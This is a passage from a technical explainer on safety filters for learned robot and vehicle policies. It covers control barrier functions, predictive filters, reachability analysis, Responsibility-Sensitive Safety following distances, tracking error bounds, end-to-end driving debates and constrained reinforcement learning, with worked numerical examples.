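| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s² | 0.02 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s² | 0.18 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 0.50 m |
| 0.8 m | 1.6 m/s | 3.2 m/s² | 1.28 m |

When this robot is more than half a metre from the wall, the filter allows speeds too high for it to stop before hitting the wall. A smaller $\alpha$ would increase this threshold distance, but it would also make the robot move very slowly near any obstacle.

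Ames and colleagues describe a better barrier for machines with limited actuators. Engineers choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define $h$ as the smallest distance to the wall at any moment during that manoeuvre:

$$h(x)=\inf_{\tau\ge0}\ \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau,x)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the manoeuvre, $\phi_\beta(\tau,x)$ is the state it leads to after $\tau$ seconds, and $\rho$ is the distance to the wall. For a robot at distance $d$ with forward speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, this gives

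$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The filter now limits the acceleration $a$, and $\dot h=-v(1+a/b)$. Full braking makes $\dot h$ zero, so every safe state has at least one allowed command, which the plain distance did not guarantee. At a distance of 0.3 m and a speed of 0.6 m/s, $h$ is 0.12 m. With $\alpha=2$, the robot must then brake at 0.6 m/s² or more, which it can do.

This barrier accounts only for the chosen manoeuvre, so one based on braking alone would reject some states from which the robot could escape by swerving. For complicated machines, engineers have to simulate the manoeuvre numerically and estimate how $h$ changes with each part of the state. Ames and colleagues note that this becomes difficult as the state gains dimensions.

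Using distance alone as $h$ causes another problem when the policy commands forces or accelerations. These commands affect the distance only by changing the speed, so they don't appear in $\dot h$ and the filter has nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues solve this by differentiating again and limiting $\ddot h$, where the command does appear, according to the current values of $h$ and $\dot h$. The constants in this limit depend on the starting state. For example, if a robot starts 0.3 m from the wall and approaches it at 0.6 m/s, one of the constants must be at least 0.6/0.3, or 2 per second. The method doesn't guarantee that the brakes are strong enough to meet the limit.

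Sometimes no command within the actuators' limits satisfies the safety condition, for example when a person steps in front of a moving robot. Cheng and colleagues add a slack variable, which relaxes the condition at a very high penalty, so the program always returns a command within those limits. If the slack never exceeds $\epsilon$, the state stays where $h\ge-\epsilon/\eta$, which limits the violation. They also estimate the model's errors from data and add a safety margin proportional to the estimate's uncertainty. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, and the margin shrinks as the robot collects more data.

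A robot can get stuck even when the filter keeps it safe. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns points where the filter cancels the policy's command and the robot comes to rest. This could happen if a policy drove the robot straight at a pillar to reach a goal behind it. The allowed command closest to the policy's would be to stop, and turning left would be no closer than turning right.

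*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same quadratic program to commands from VLAs, with ellipsoids around the gripper and the obstacle. Huang and colleagues do the same. Other researchers learn $h$ from a network's internal representation of the scene.

### Keeping a stopping plan in reserve

Engineers often can't write down a valid barrier for a complicated machine. A predictive safety filter searches for a recovery plan in every control cycle instead. The version that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, propose accepts a command only if further commands could then bring the machine to a known safe state:

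$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_\pi-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\ \ x_i\in X,\ \ u_i\in U,\ \ x_N\in S$$

The set $X$ contains the permitted states, and $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. The terminal safe set $S$ contains states from which a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a robot arm, these could be states in which it is still and away from people. The machine carries out only the first command, $u_0$, and the filter searches again at the next step.

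If the search finds no safe plan, the filter falls back on the one from the previous step. The machine has already carried out the first command of that plan, and the remaining $N-1$ still lead to the safe set $S$. The filter uses them until a new search succeeds or the machine reaches $S$, where the simple controller takes over. Safety follows by induction, because a safe plan exists at the start and every step either produces a new one or leaves the rest of the old one.

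The robot in the earlier example is 0.3 m from the wall, moving at 0.6 m/s and able to brake at 1.0 m/s². The policy requests an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The robot would then be travelling at 0.7 m/s with 0.235 m left, but would need 0.245 m to stop, so the filter can't find a plan that stops it before the wall. The highest acceleration that leaves enough room to stop is about 0.87 m/s².

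In the same state, the braking barrier required the robot to slow down. Both filters prevent the collision if the model is accurate. But the predictive filter lets the robot speed up until the last moment and then applies full braking, so it interferes less with the policy and leaves less room for error.

Wabersich and Zeilinger account for model error by surrounding each predicted state with a region of uncertainty that grows further into the plan. The filter tightens the constraints on the predicted states so that the actual state stays within the original limits with a chosen probability. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting the upright position.

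The guarantee still depends on the model. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail and endanger the machine. The paper adds a second optimisation with relaxed constraints, which always has a solution and steers the machine back to states where the original filter works.

Moving obstacles cause a different failure. If a pedestrian steps into the robot's stopping path after the last successful search, the stored plan leads to a collision. The filter can prevent this only if it has already accounted for where the pedestrian might go, which would make it reject more commands.

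### Calculating the whole safe set in advance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability determines, for every state at once, whether the machine could still avoid failure. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) sets this up as a game in which one player chooses commands to keep the machine out of a set of failure states, and the other chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, to push it into them. The states from which the second player can always force a failure form the "backward reachable tube", and the filter has to keep the machine out of it.

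Without disturbances, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) defines the value of a state as

$$V(x)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \inf_{t}\ \ell(x_t)$$

where $\ell$ is a measure such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. $V$ is therefore the closest the machine comes to the obstacle if it uses the best possible sequence of commands. If $V$ is negative, no sequence avoids a collision.

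For the robot facing the wall, the best sequence of commands is full braking, so $V$ equals the braking barrier $d-v^2/2b$. If a disturbance could cancel up to 0.2 m/s² of the braking, only 0.8 m/s² would remain in the worst case, and $V$ at 0.3 m and 0.6 m/s would fall from 0.12 m to 0.075 m. For machines that can also steer, the calculation finds the best manoeuvre, so no one has to choose it. The resulting safe set is the largest that the model and the assumed disturbances allow.

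A filter can use $V$ the way Simplex uses its safe set, taking over only when the system nears the edge of the set. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, a controller derived from $V$ never lets $V$ decrease, so it would be far too cautious if it ran all the time.

Calculating $V$ can take too much computation. The standard method divides each state variable into grid points and calculates a value for every combination. With 100 points per variable, the robot facing the wall needs 10,000 values, one for each pair of distance and speed. A system with six variables needs a trillion values. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, so it needs $10^{28}$ values, far more than any computer can store. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concludes that this exponential growth makes direct use of the method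 intractable in most cases.

Many researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate $V$. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) calculates the safety value as the measured distance to the obstacles minus a correction for the robot's motion. The network learns only the correction, which cannot be negative, so even a bad estimate never places the inside of a detected obstacle in the safe set. But if the correction is too small for a fast robot, the filter will brake too late.

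In Derajić's simulations and hardware tests, ground and flying robots avoided collisions better with the learned functions than with geometric or hand-designed methods. A version that replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands works for systems with up to 13 state variables. Derajić appropriately calls the learned functions barrier "candidates", since training alone doesn't prove that they satisfy the CBF condition in every state.

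*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) combines a learned $V$ with a condition much like the CBF's. In each cycle, the filter tests 129 candidate commands, including the requested one, the extremes of the permitted range, random variations and a learned recovery action. It then chooses the candidate closest to the requested command that keeps $V$ from falling too fast. This avoids solving a quadratic program, but the filter can miss a better command between the candidates.

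### The minimum following distance between cars

Other cars are harder to treat as obstacles because people drive them. A filter that allowed for everything other drivers could do would never let a car onto a motorway, since a car in the middle lane can't prevent the cars around it from hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a more modest goal called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which requires a car never to cause an accident, as long as other drivers stay within certain reasonable limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote the paper while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

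For one car following another, RSS considers the worst case within those limits. The front car brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time $\rho$, then brakes at the gentlest rate that the rule permits. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

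where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and the brackets replace a negative result with zero. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers while it responds, the third is its stopping distance and the last is the front car's.

Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s² during it. The rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s² and the front car at no more than 8 m/s². Then

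$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+55.1-25\approx40.4\ \text{m}$$

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must give a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for the first half second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car behaves as assumed. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

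*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later expressed these rules as formal models, with one safety theorem for cars travelling in the same direction and another for cars approaching each other. Approaching cars need far more room because both have to stop. If both have the same response time, acceleration and braking, two approaching cars each travelling at 20 m/s need about 131 m between them.

The guarantee depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the rear car must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks from 40.4 m to 22 m, but every emergency stop becomes harsher for its passengers and for the car behind. A response time of one second increases the gap to 56.5 m. Without an assumption about how hard the front car can brake, the software has to treat that car as a stationary object, and the gap grows to more than 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent normal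 traffic, and argue that regulators should set the values.

For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use a simpler barrier, $h=D-\tau v$, where $D$ is the gap to the car in front and $\tau$ is a fixed time gap. The RSS distance corresponds to a time gap of 2.0 seconds at 20 m/s and, under the same assumptions, 2.6 seconds (79 m) at 30 m/s. A fixed time gap that is long enough in town may therefore be too short on a motorway.

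The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², or if ice keeps the rear car from braking at 4 m/s². RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but the car then has to detect the ice. It also has separate rules for right of way, places with limited visibility, and careless cut-ins, which can eliminate a safe gap.

### When the machine doesn't follow the command

All of these methods approve a command or the motion that a model predicts from it, but the low-level controller never produces that motion perfectly. The Toyota in DrivingBench steered less than the models commanded, and an arm whose controller acts like a spring can miss its target. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons holds the gripper 5 cm from its target.

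Delay can turn a series of safe commands into a collision. Suppose that the robot near the wall changes speed gradually, according to $\dot v=(v_{\text{cmd}}-v)/T$, where $T$ measures how slowly it responds. The policy keeps requesting 1.0 m/s, so the filter keeps sending the highest allowed speed, $v_{\text{cmd}}=\alpha h$. Since $\dot h=-v$, the distance follows

$$T\ddot h+\dot h+\alpha h=0$$

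This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. If $\alpha T$ is at most 1/4 and the robot starts within the speed limit, $h$ falls smoothly towards zero. If $\alpha T$ is larger, $h$ swings past zero and the robot hits the wall. With $\alpha=2$, the robot is safe only if $T$ is at most 0.125 seconds. If $T=0.5$ seconds and the robot starts 0.3 m from the wall at 0.6 m/s, it hits the wall after 0.6 seconds at about 0.33 m/s, even though every command it received satisfied the CBF condition.

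Engineers can compensate for the delay by adding a margin, reducing $\alpha$ or including the delay in the filter's model. For the slow robot, $\alpha$ would have to fall to 0.5 per second, which would limit the robot's speed to 0.15 m/s at a distance of 0.3 m.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) gives a general bound on how much safety a learned policy can lose through poor tracking. In a cascade system, an inner state affects an outer state but not the other way round. For example, a drone's pitch angle determines how it accelerates, but its position does not affect how it rotates. The policy is trained on a simplified model in which the drone adopts each commanded angle immediately. It must keep the probability of leaving the safe set at any point in a run of $T$ steps to at most $\delta$. On the full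 system, a tracking controller turns the commanded angle into a turning force, and the policy is not trained further.

Let $e_t$ be the expected difference between the commanded and actual angle at step $t$, and $d_t$ a limit on the expected change in the command since the previous step. The bound assumes that the controller satisfies

$$e_t\le\lambda e_{t-1}+\beta d_t$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old error that remains after a step, and $\beta$ determines how much new error a change of command creates. If $D$ is an upper limit on the sum of all the $d_t$, then

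$$P(\text{safe throughout the run})\ \ge\ 1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\lambda}$$

$L$ measures how strongly an error in the angle changes the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity. The proof starts from the simplified model, where the policy is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. A tracking error can change the probabilities at each step by at most $Le_t$, so the probability of staying safe falls by at most $L$ times the sum of the errors. Each new error shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ at every later step, so it adds at most $1/(1-\lambda)$ times its original size to that sum.

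For illustration, let $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.1$, $e_0=0$, $\beta=0.5$ and $D=1$. If half of the tracking error remains after each step, the bound guarantees safety with a probability of at least 0.875. If 90% remains, the guarantee falls to 0.475, and at 95% the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Engineers can improve the guarantee by using a better controller or by training the policy to change its commands less abruptly. Rabiei and colleagues also suggest training with a stricter $\delta$ to compensate for the expected loss in safety.

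The bound is probably too loose to certify a real drone. $D$ adds up every change of command in the run, so a long flight can make the guarantee meaningless even if the controller tracks well throughout. $L$ is also largest when the motion contains little randomness, because a tiny error in the angle then leads to a clearly different next state. Rabiei and colleagues' equations for their simulated drone contain no randomness, so no finite $L$ would satisfy their assumption.

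Their experiment does support the general conclusion. The drone had to reach a target on the edge of the safe set, and they varied how quickly its controller corrected the angle and how strongly it damped oscillations. In 100 flights per setting, the drone left the safe set only when the controller was both slow, with a natural frequency of 5 radians per second or less, and poorly damped, with a damping ratio of 0.6 or less. Tracking errors were also largest in that range. For the other settings, 100 flights without a violation are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%, slightly above the 2.5% that the policy was allowed in training.

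## The case for removing the intermediate interfaces

A safety filter relies on quantities that engineers define in advance, such as the positions of obstacles. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, and Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, would rather drop these intermediate descriptions and train one large network to drive from sensor data.

### Tesla's reasons for a single network

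Tesla once used separate modules too. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer-vision conference in October 2025, Elluswamy said the modules had been much easier to debug, but Tesla found it very hard to express human preferences in code. His example is braking for an obstacle. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has 100 metres to stop. It can brake at 2 m/s² straight away, or carry on for 67 metres and then brake at 6 m/s². Both are safe, but passengers find late braking uncomfortable and very early braking slow, and the best compromise changes with speed and situation. Elluswamy thinks a network can learn this compromise from recordings of human drivers more easily than a programmer can write it down.

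He also calls the interface between perception and planning ill-defined and lossy. If perception software is only 60% sure that a shape is a pedestrian, the planner should account for that doubt, but it is hard to carry such doubts through every module. In the February 2026 talk *Ashok Elluswamy: Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he says that modular systems have "leaky abstractions", meaning that the planner can't rely on perception's summary because the right decision often depends on details the summary omits. In one of his videos, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In another, a Tesla backs up and drives around geese that are standing still. The birds' leg movements distinguished the two situations, and Elluswamy jokes that a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" to tell them apart.

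Elluswamy also argues that conventional software with many branches can take longer in some scenes than in others, whereas a network of fixed size takes about the same time for every input. Tesla's network issues a control command 36 times a second. He also cites the "bitter lesson", the observation that scaling up a simple architecture often works better than adding hand-designed parts.

Most of these arguments don't require a monolithic architecture. The braking example is a reason to learn the planner from data, but a learned planner could still work from a list of objects. In a post on X quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy also cites end-to-end training as an advantage, but Waymo trains its separate modules end to end too. Several fixed-size networks in a row would also have predictable latency, and Elluswamy says Tesla's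 model can reason for longer when necessary, which makes its latency less predictable. Lost information is therefore his main argument against the interface itself.

His videos are good evidence that Tesla's system has handled some strange scenes well. They don't show that a modular system with the same data would have failed, and he doesn't compare the two.

### Wayve's argument from new cities and new cars

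Kendall puts more weight on generalisation, the ability to handle roads and vehicles that were not in the training data. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he explains that Wayve supplies many carmakers, whose vehicles have different cameras, radar and lidar. Building a separate network for each vehicle would be too much work for the company, so it trains one base model, which accounts for more than 99% of the cost and effort, and then adapts it to each vehicle.

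Wayve began driving in Tokyo in a newly received Nissan, four months before journalists rode in the car there. When it expanded from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to come within 10% of its best performance. It needed less for Germany because the model had already learned to drive on the right. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a large learned model can adapt quickly. They are weaker evidence for removing the interfaces, because Understanding AI judges that Waymo's more modular system can also generalise to new cities.

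Kendall is sceptical of companies that want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees". He says combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. This worry is reasonable because hand-written rules are most likely to be wrong in the unusual scenes where a learned policy is supposed to help.

Yet Kendall also says that more data alone won't remove a model's hallucinations, and that the architecture must be functionally safe. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its model but no explanation of what it does. Kendall describes the model as producing "a safe trajectory", which another program could check. He therefore seems to object more to hand-written driving rules than to separate safety components in general.

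### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Elluswamy's main example is a large puddle that covers a car's side of the road. The car can drive through it or go around it by entering the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous. In his video, the view ahead is clear and nobody is coming, so the car should go around. A rule to avoid puddles and a rule to stay out of the oncoming lane can't determine which option is right. He added in February that seeing no oncoming car isn't enough to justify going around, because something may be blocking the view of the road.

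A small calculation shows what an interface can lose here. Suppose that two scenes are equally likely. In one the driver can see far ahead, and in the other a parked van blocks the view. Perception software sends the planner the same message in both cases:

| Scene | Message to the planner | Cost of driving through the puddle | Cost of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | "Puddle, no oncoming car detected" | 1 | 0 |
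| Blocked view | "Puddle, no oncoming car detected" | 1 | 10 |

The planner has to respond the same way to both scenes. Driving through the puddle always carries a penalty of 1. Crossing carries a penalty of 0 half the time and 10 the other half, or 5 on average. A planner that uses only the message therefore does best by always driving through the puddle, for an average penalty of 1. A policy with access to the full scene can cross when the view is clear and drive through the puddle when it isn't, for an average penalty of 0.5. The interface doubles the average penalty even though its message is accurate.

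In general, if $c(a,s)$ is the cost of action $a$ in scene $s$, and $m$ is the message, then

$$\min_a\ \mathbb E\big[c(a,s)\mid m\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\Big[\min_a\ c(a,s)\ \Big|\ m\Big]$$

The left side is the cost of choosing one action for all the scenes that produce the same message, and the right side is the cost of choosing an action for each scene separately. The two are equal if the same action is best in all of those scenes. An interface can therefore discard a lot of information, such as the colour of every parked car, without making the driving worse.

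The loss also depends on how common the blocked view is. If it occurs in a fraction $p$ of these scenes, the best rule based on the message has an average penalty of $\min(1,10p)$, compared with $p$ for the best rule based on the full scene. The gap is largest at $p=0.1$, where the penalties are 1 and 0.1. At $p=0.05$, a planner using only the message does best by crossing every time, with an average penalty of 0.5, so it enters the oncoming lane with its view blocked in one scene out of 20.

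This example does not require a single network, because the message to the planner could also include the visible range. Suppose that going around the puddle takes four seconds at 10 m/s, and that oncoming cars may travel at 20 m/s. The car and an oncoming vehicle would approach each other at 30 m/s, so the planner needs 120 metres of visibly empty road. With the visible range in the message, the planner can distinguish the two scenes, and the average cost falls to 0.5.

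Elluswamy's side can answer that this only repairs an omission someone has noticed. In another of his videos, the car in front starts to spin on a motorway, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. A planner could do the same if it received every nearby car's turning rate, but engineers would have to add that input too. Waymo keeps separate modules, yet its co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

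Uncertainty makes the list longer still. To describe 20 yes-or-no facts completely, including how they depend on one another, perception software would need to send more than a million probabilities. Sending one probability per fact requires much less data but omits the dependencies. For instance, a planner might receive a 50% probability of a cyclist to the left of a van and a 50% probability of one to the right. It couldn't distinguish one cyclist in an uncertain place from two separate detections that might both be false.

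But the inequality compares the best possible rules, and training may not find them. According to the translation of Elluswamy's post in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), the network has to reduce about 2 billion pieces of input, covering 30 seconds of video and other data, to a steering command and an acceleration. He acknowledges that the network can easily learn spurious correlations. To counter this, Tesla selects unusual situations from a fleet that drives the equivalent of 500 years every day.

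In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, the independent blogger qwagrox doubts that this solves the problem. A network trained to imitate people might learn to steer around dark, reflective patches and then swerve to avoid a sheet of black plastic. This is a thought experiment, not a test of Tesla's system, but the puddle could cause a similar mistake. If nearly all the recorded drivers who crossed the line had a clear view, and few recordings show a blocked one, "always go around" would fit the data almost as well as the correct rule.

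### After the decision

The puddle example concerns the interface between perception and planning. Once a network with access to the full scene has planned a path around the puddle, it can send the low-level controller only a trajectory without making the choice worse, because the trajectory already accounts for the visible range. Tesla's network still outputs steering and acceleration, and a program could limit both, as openpilot does.

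The same loss can return if a checker has less information than the policy. A checker that forbids crossing the line would force the car through the puddle every time and raise the average cost from 0.5 to 1. One that allows crossing whenever no oncoming car is detected would not interfere with a good policy, but it would also let a bad policy cross blind. To distinguish safe crossings from blind ones, the checker needs to know the visible range. It still needs far less information than a planner, because it judges only whether a manoeuvre is safe, while the policy handles comfort, progress and courtesy.

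A trajectory sets where the machine should be at each moment, but the machine may turn out to be slower or heavier than the plan assumed.

### What a planned trajectory costs a racing drone

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* on a drone that had to fly through seven gates as fast as possible. They compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with two methods from optimal control, which calculates commands from a mathematical model of the machine. Trajectory tracking takes hours to calculate the fastest possible flight in advance, then follows it. Contouring control is given a path to follow but sets the timing during the flight.

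The policy had no path at all. At each step it earned a reward for getting closer to the next gate:

$$r_k=\|g-p_{k-1}\|-\|g-p_k\|-b\,\|\omega_k\|$$

Here $g$ is the centre of the gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position, and the last term is a small penalty for fast rotation. The drone lost 10 points for a collision and gained 10 for finishing the race.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for training or optimisation. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model with varied thrust and drag, in a more realistic simulation, and on a real drone. In simulation, each method started from 50 random positions.

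| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps on the simple model, but on the real drone it crashed immediately after launch. The fastest trajectory uses nearly all the available thrust, so the drone can't catch up if it falls behind. At 20 m/s, a drone that is a tenth of a second late is 2 metres from its planned position, even if it's on the path. The controller treats those 2 metres as an error and may cut a corner to remove them. The learned policy has no schedule to keep, so it can fly to the next gate from wherever it is.

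Reinforcement learning could have performed better because it optimised more effectively or because it had a better objective, so Song and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. They trained a reinforcement-learning policy to follow the planned trajectory, using the same cost function as the conventional controller. The policy tracked the trajectory less accurately than the controller, and both failed in the realistic simulation. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to track the trajectory and another to make progress through the gates, this time without varying the drone's properties during training. The gate-progress policy passed every gate in the realistic simulation, and the tracking policy failed. They conclude that reinforcement learning performed better because it could optimise a better objective, and that splitting the task into planning and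 control had limited the conventional methods.

The experiment supports this well for a trajectory planned in advance. A self-driving policy usually computes a new trajectory several times a second from the car's current position, so a delay has less time to build up. Contouring control also outperformed trajectory tracking in every test, apart from slightly slower laps on the simple model, which suggests that the trajectory's timing caused much of the poor performance. Song and colleagues didn't test a learned policy that keeps sending new trajectories to a controller, which would be the closest comparison to a self-driving car.

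The loss also matters mostly when the machine is near its physical limits. Earlier researchers had flown the planned trajectory on a real drone with 100% success by planning for less thrust than the drone could deliver. Their laps took 6.12 seconds, about 14% longer than the learned policy's. That slowdown would be acceptable for most delivery robots, but a car swerving on a wet road may need all the grip it has.

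With a more powerful drone, the learned policy reached 108 km/h, completed all 15 test laps and beat three professional pilots. However, a motion-capture system gave the policy nearly perfect measurements of the drone's position, and the arena had no unexpected obstacles.

### Commands closer to the motors

Song and colleagues removed the trajectory but kept another interface. Their policy outputs a total thrust and a rate of rotation about each axis, which a faster low-level controller turns into rotor commands. An earlier comparison explains why they kept this interface. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained otherwise identical policies to output either a velocity, a total thrust with rotation rates, or a separate thrust for each of the four rotors. Each policy learned to follow more than 600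 trajectories in simulation.

Learned policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates transferred from simulation to a real drone more reliably than policies that commanded each rotor, because the low-level controller could use motion-sensor readings to correct some of the differences between simulation and reality. An interface can therefore make a learned policy more robust. Policies that command velocity also transfer easily, but they flew with much less agility because they can't make full use of the drone's abilities.

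*OmniDrones* (2023), a simulation platform for training drones, produced a similar ranking. Policies that controlled the rotors directly or commanded rotation rates consistently performed best, and velocity commands were insufficient for tasks that needed fine control. *OmniDrones* cautions that better tuning of the controllers could change the results considerably.

*Race to Recovery* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting at the limit of a vehicle's handling. One of its main examples is a policy that set superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo, trained with a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for hitting walls. However, the controlled drifts in full-size cars that the paper cites used model-based methods.

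Thrust and rotation-rate commands, like motor torques, are hard to check for collisions. To check them, a program would have to predict the flight of Song and colleagues' drone from its speed, tilt and battery voltage, and the voltage dropped sharply during fast laps. At 108 km/h, the drone travels 30 cm between commands.

### Training safety into the weights

If there is no readable command to filter, developers can try to make the policy itself avoid accidents. Elluswamy confirmed in February 2026 that Tesla trains its driving network in a learned simulator, with rewards or penalties for events such as collisions. It is hard to choose the size of a fixed penalty. If cutting a corner earns 1 extra point and carries a 5% risk of a collision, the policy gains on average from cutting it whenever the penalty is below 20 points. A very large penalty can teach a robot to stay still.

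A constrained Markov decision process replaces the fixed penalty with a budget. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each action leads to a new state and earns a reward $r_t$. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c_t$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

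where $d$ is the budget, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can give later steps less weight.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which reports gains in safe success rate, uses this method to train a VLA for a robot arm. The VLA practises inside a network that predicts the video that would follow from each action, so its mistakes break nothing. One program scores progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at every step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, which stands in for the sum in the formula. Training proceeds in rounds:

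1. The VLA makes 16 attempts from the same starting point.
2. The software measures how far each attempt's reward and cost are from the group's average, in standard deviations.
3. It scores each attempt as its relative reward minus $\eta$ times its relative cost, where $\eta$ is the Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price on risk.
4. It changes the VLA's weights to make the attempts with high scores more likely.
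5. It updates the price according to the group's average cost $\bar c$:

$$\eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \eta+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big)$$

The penalty weight $\eta$ rises when the average cost exceeds the budget of 0.2, and otherwise falls towards zero. Suppose a fast attempt has a relative reward of 1.0 and a relative cost of 1.5, while a careful one has 0.2 and −0.5. The fast attempt scores higher at $\eta=0$, and the careful one scores higher once $\eta$ exceeds 0.4. If the average cost stays at 0.35, $\eta$ grows by 0.0075 each round, so starting from 0 it passes 0.4 after 54 rounds.

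A policy trained to act safely needs no readable command or obstacle map while the robot is working. *SafeDojo* argues that control barrier function (CBF) filters require precise geometry and camera calibration, which are hard to get in an unfamiliar room. A trained policy can also choose a wide route from the start, whereas a filter may intervene only when the gripper is close to a cup.

But the budget limits an average over many attempts. A policy meets a budget of 0.2 if every attempt has a cost of 0.2, and also if 80 of 100 attempts have no cost and the other 20 have a cost of 1 each. *SafeDojo* also averages within each attempt. An attempt with one step of certain contact and no risk in the other steps has a cost of only 1/16, or about 0.06, and even three such steps stay within the budget. Real collisions often last longer than that, but the calculation does not rule out any particular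 dangerous action. A CBF filter, by contrast, tests every command before the robot carries it out, although its guarantee depends on an accurate model.

Developers could make the budget much stricter. If an attempt has a cost of 1 when it includes a crash and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of a crash, and a budget of one in a million would be a strong requirement. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 3 million attempts without a crash, in conditions like those the machine will meet. Even then, a policy could always crash in a scene that comes up once in 2 million attempts and still be within the budget.

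## The case for training end to end while keeping structured interfaces

The risk penalty in *SafeDojo* can make a policy more cautious, but it gives engineers nothing to inspect. Other designs try to combine end-to-end training with inspection. Engineers connect several learned modules with outputs that people can read, such as object positions and lane lines, and train all the modules on the final driving error.

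Suppose that a perception module with weights $\theta$ produces a readable description $z$, and a planner turns $z$ into a trajectory $\tau$. If $L$ measures how far the trajectory is from a good one, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tau}\,\frac{\partial\tau}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

The middle factor measures how much the trajectory changes with each part of the description. An error in the position of a van the car is about to pass therefore affects training far more than the same error for a van across the road. Every step has to be differentiable, so modules pass on positions and probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Each module usually also keeps its own training loss, so that $z$ still describes the road.

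Guan and colleagues conclude that the right question is where to put the interfaces that must remain stable for safety, debugging and evaluation, rather than whether to choose a modular or an end-to-end system.

### UniAD, module by module

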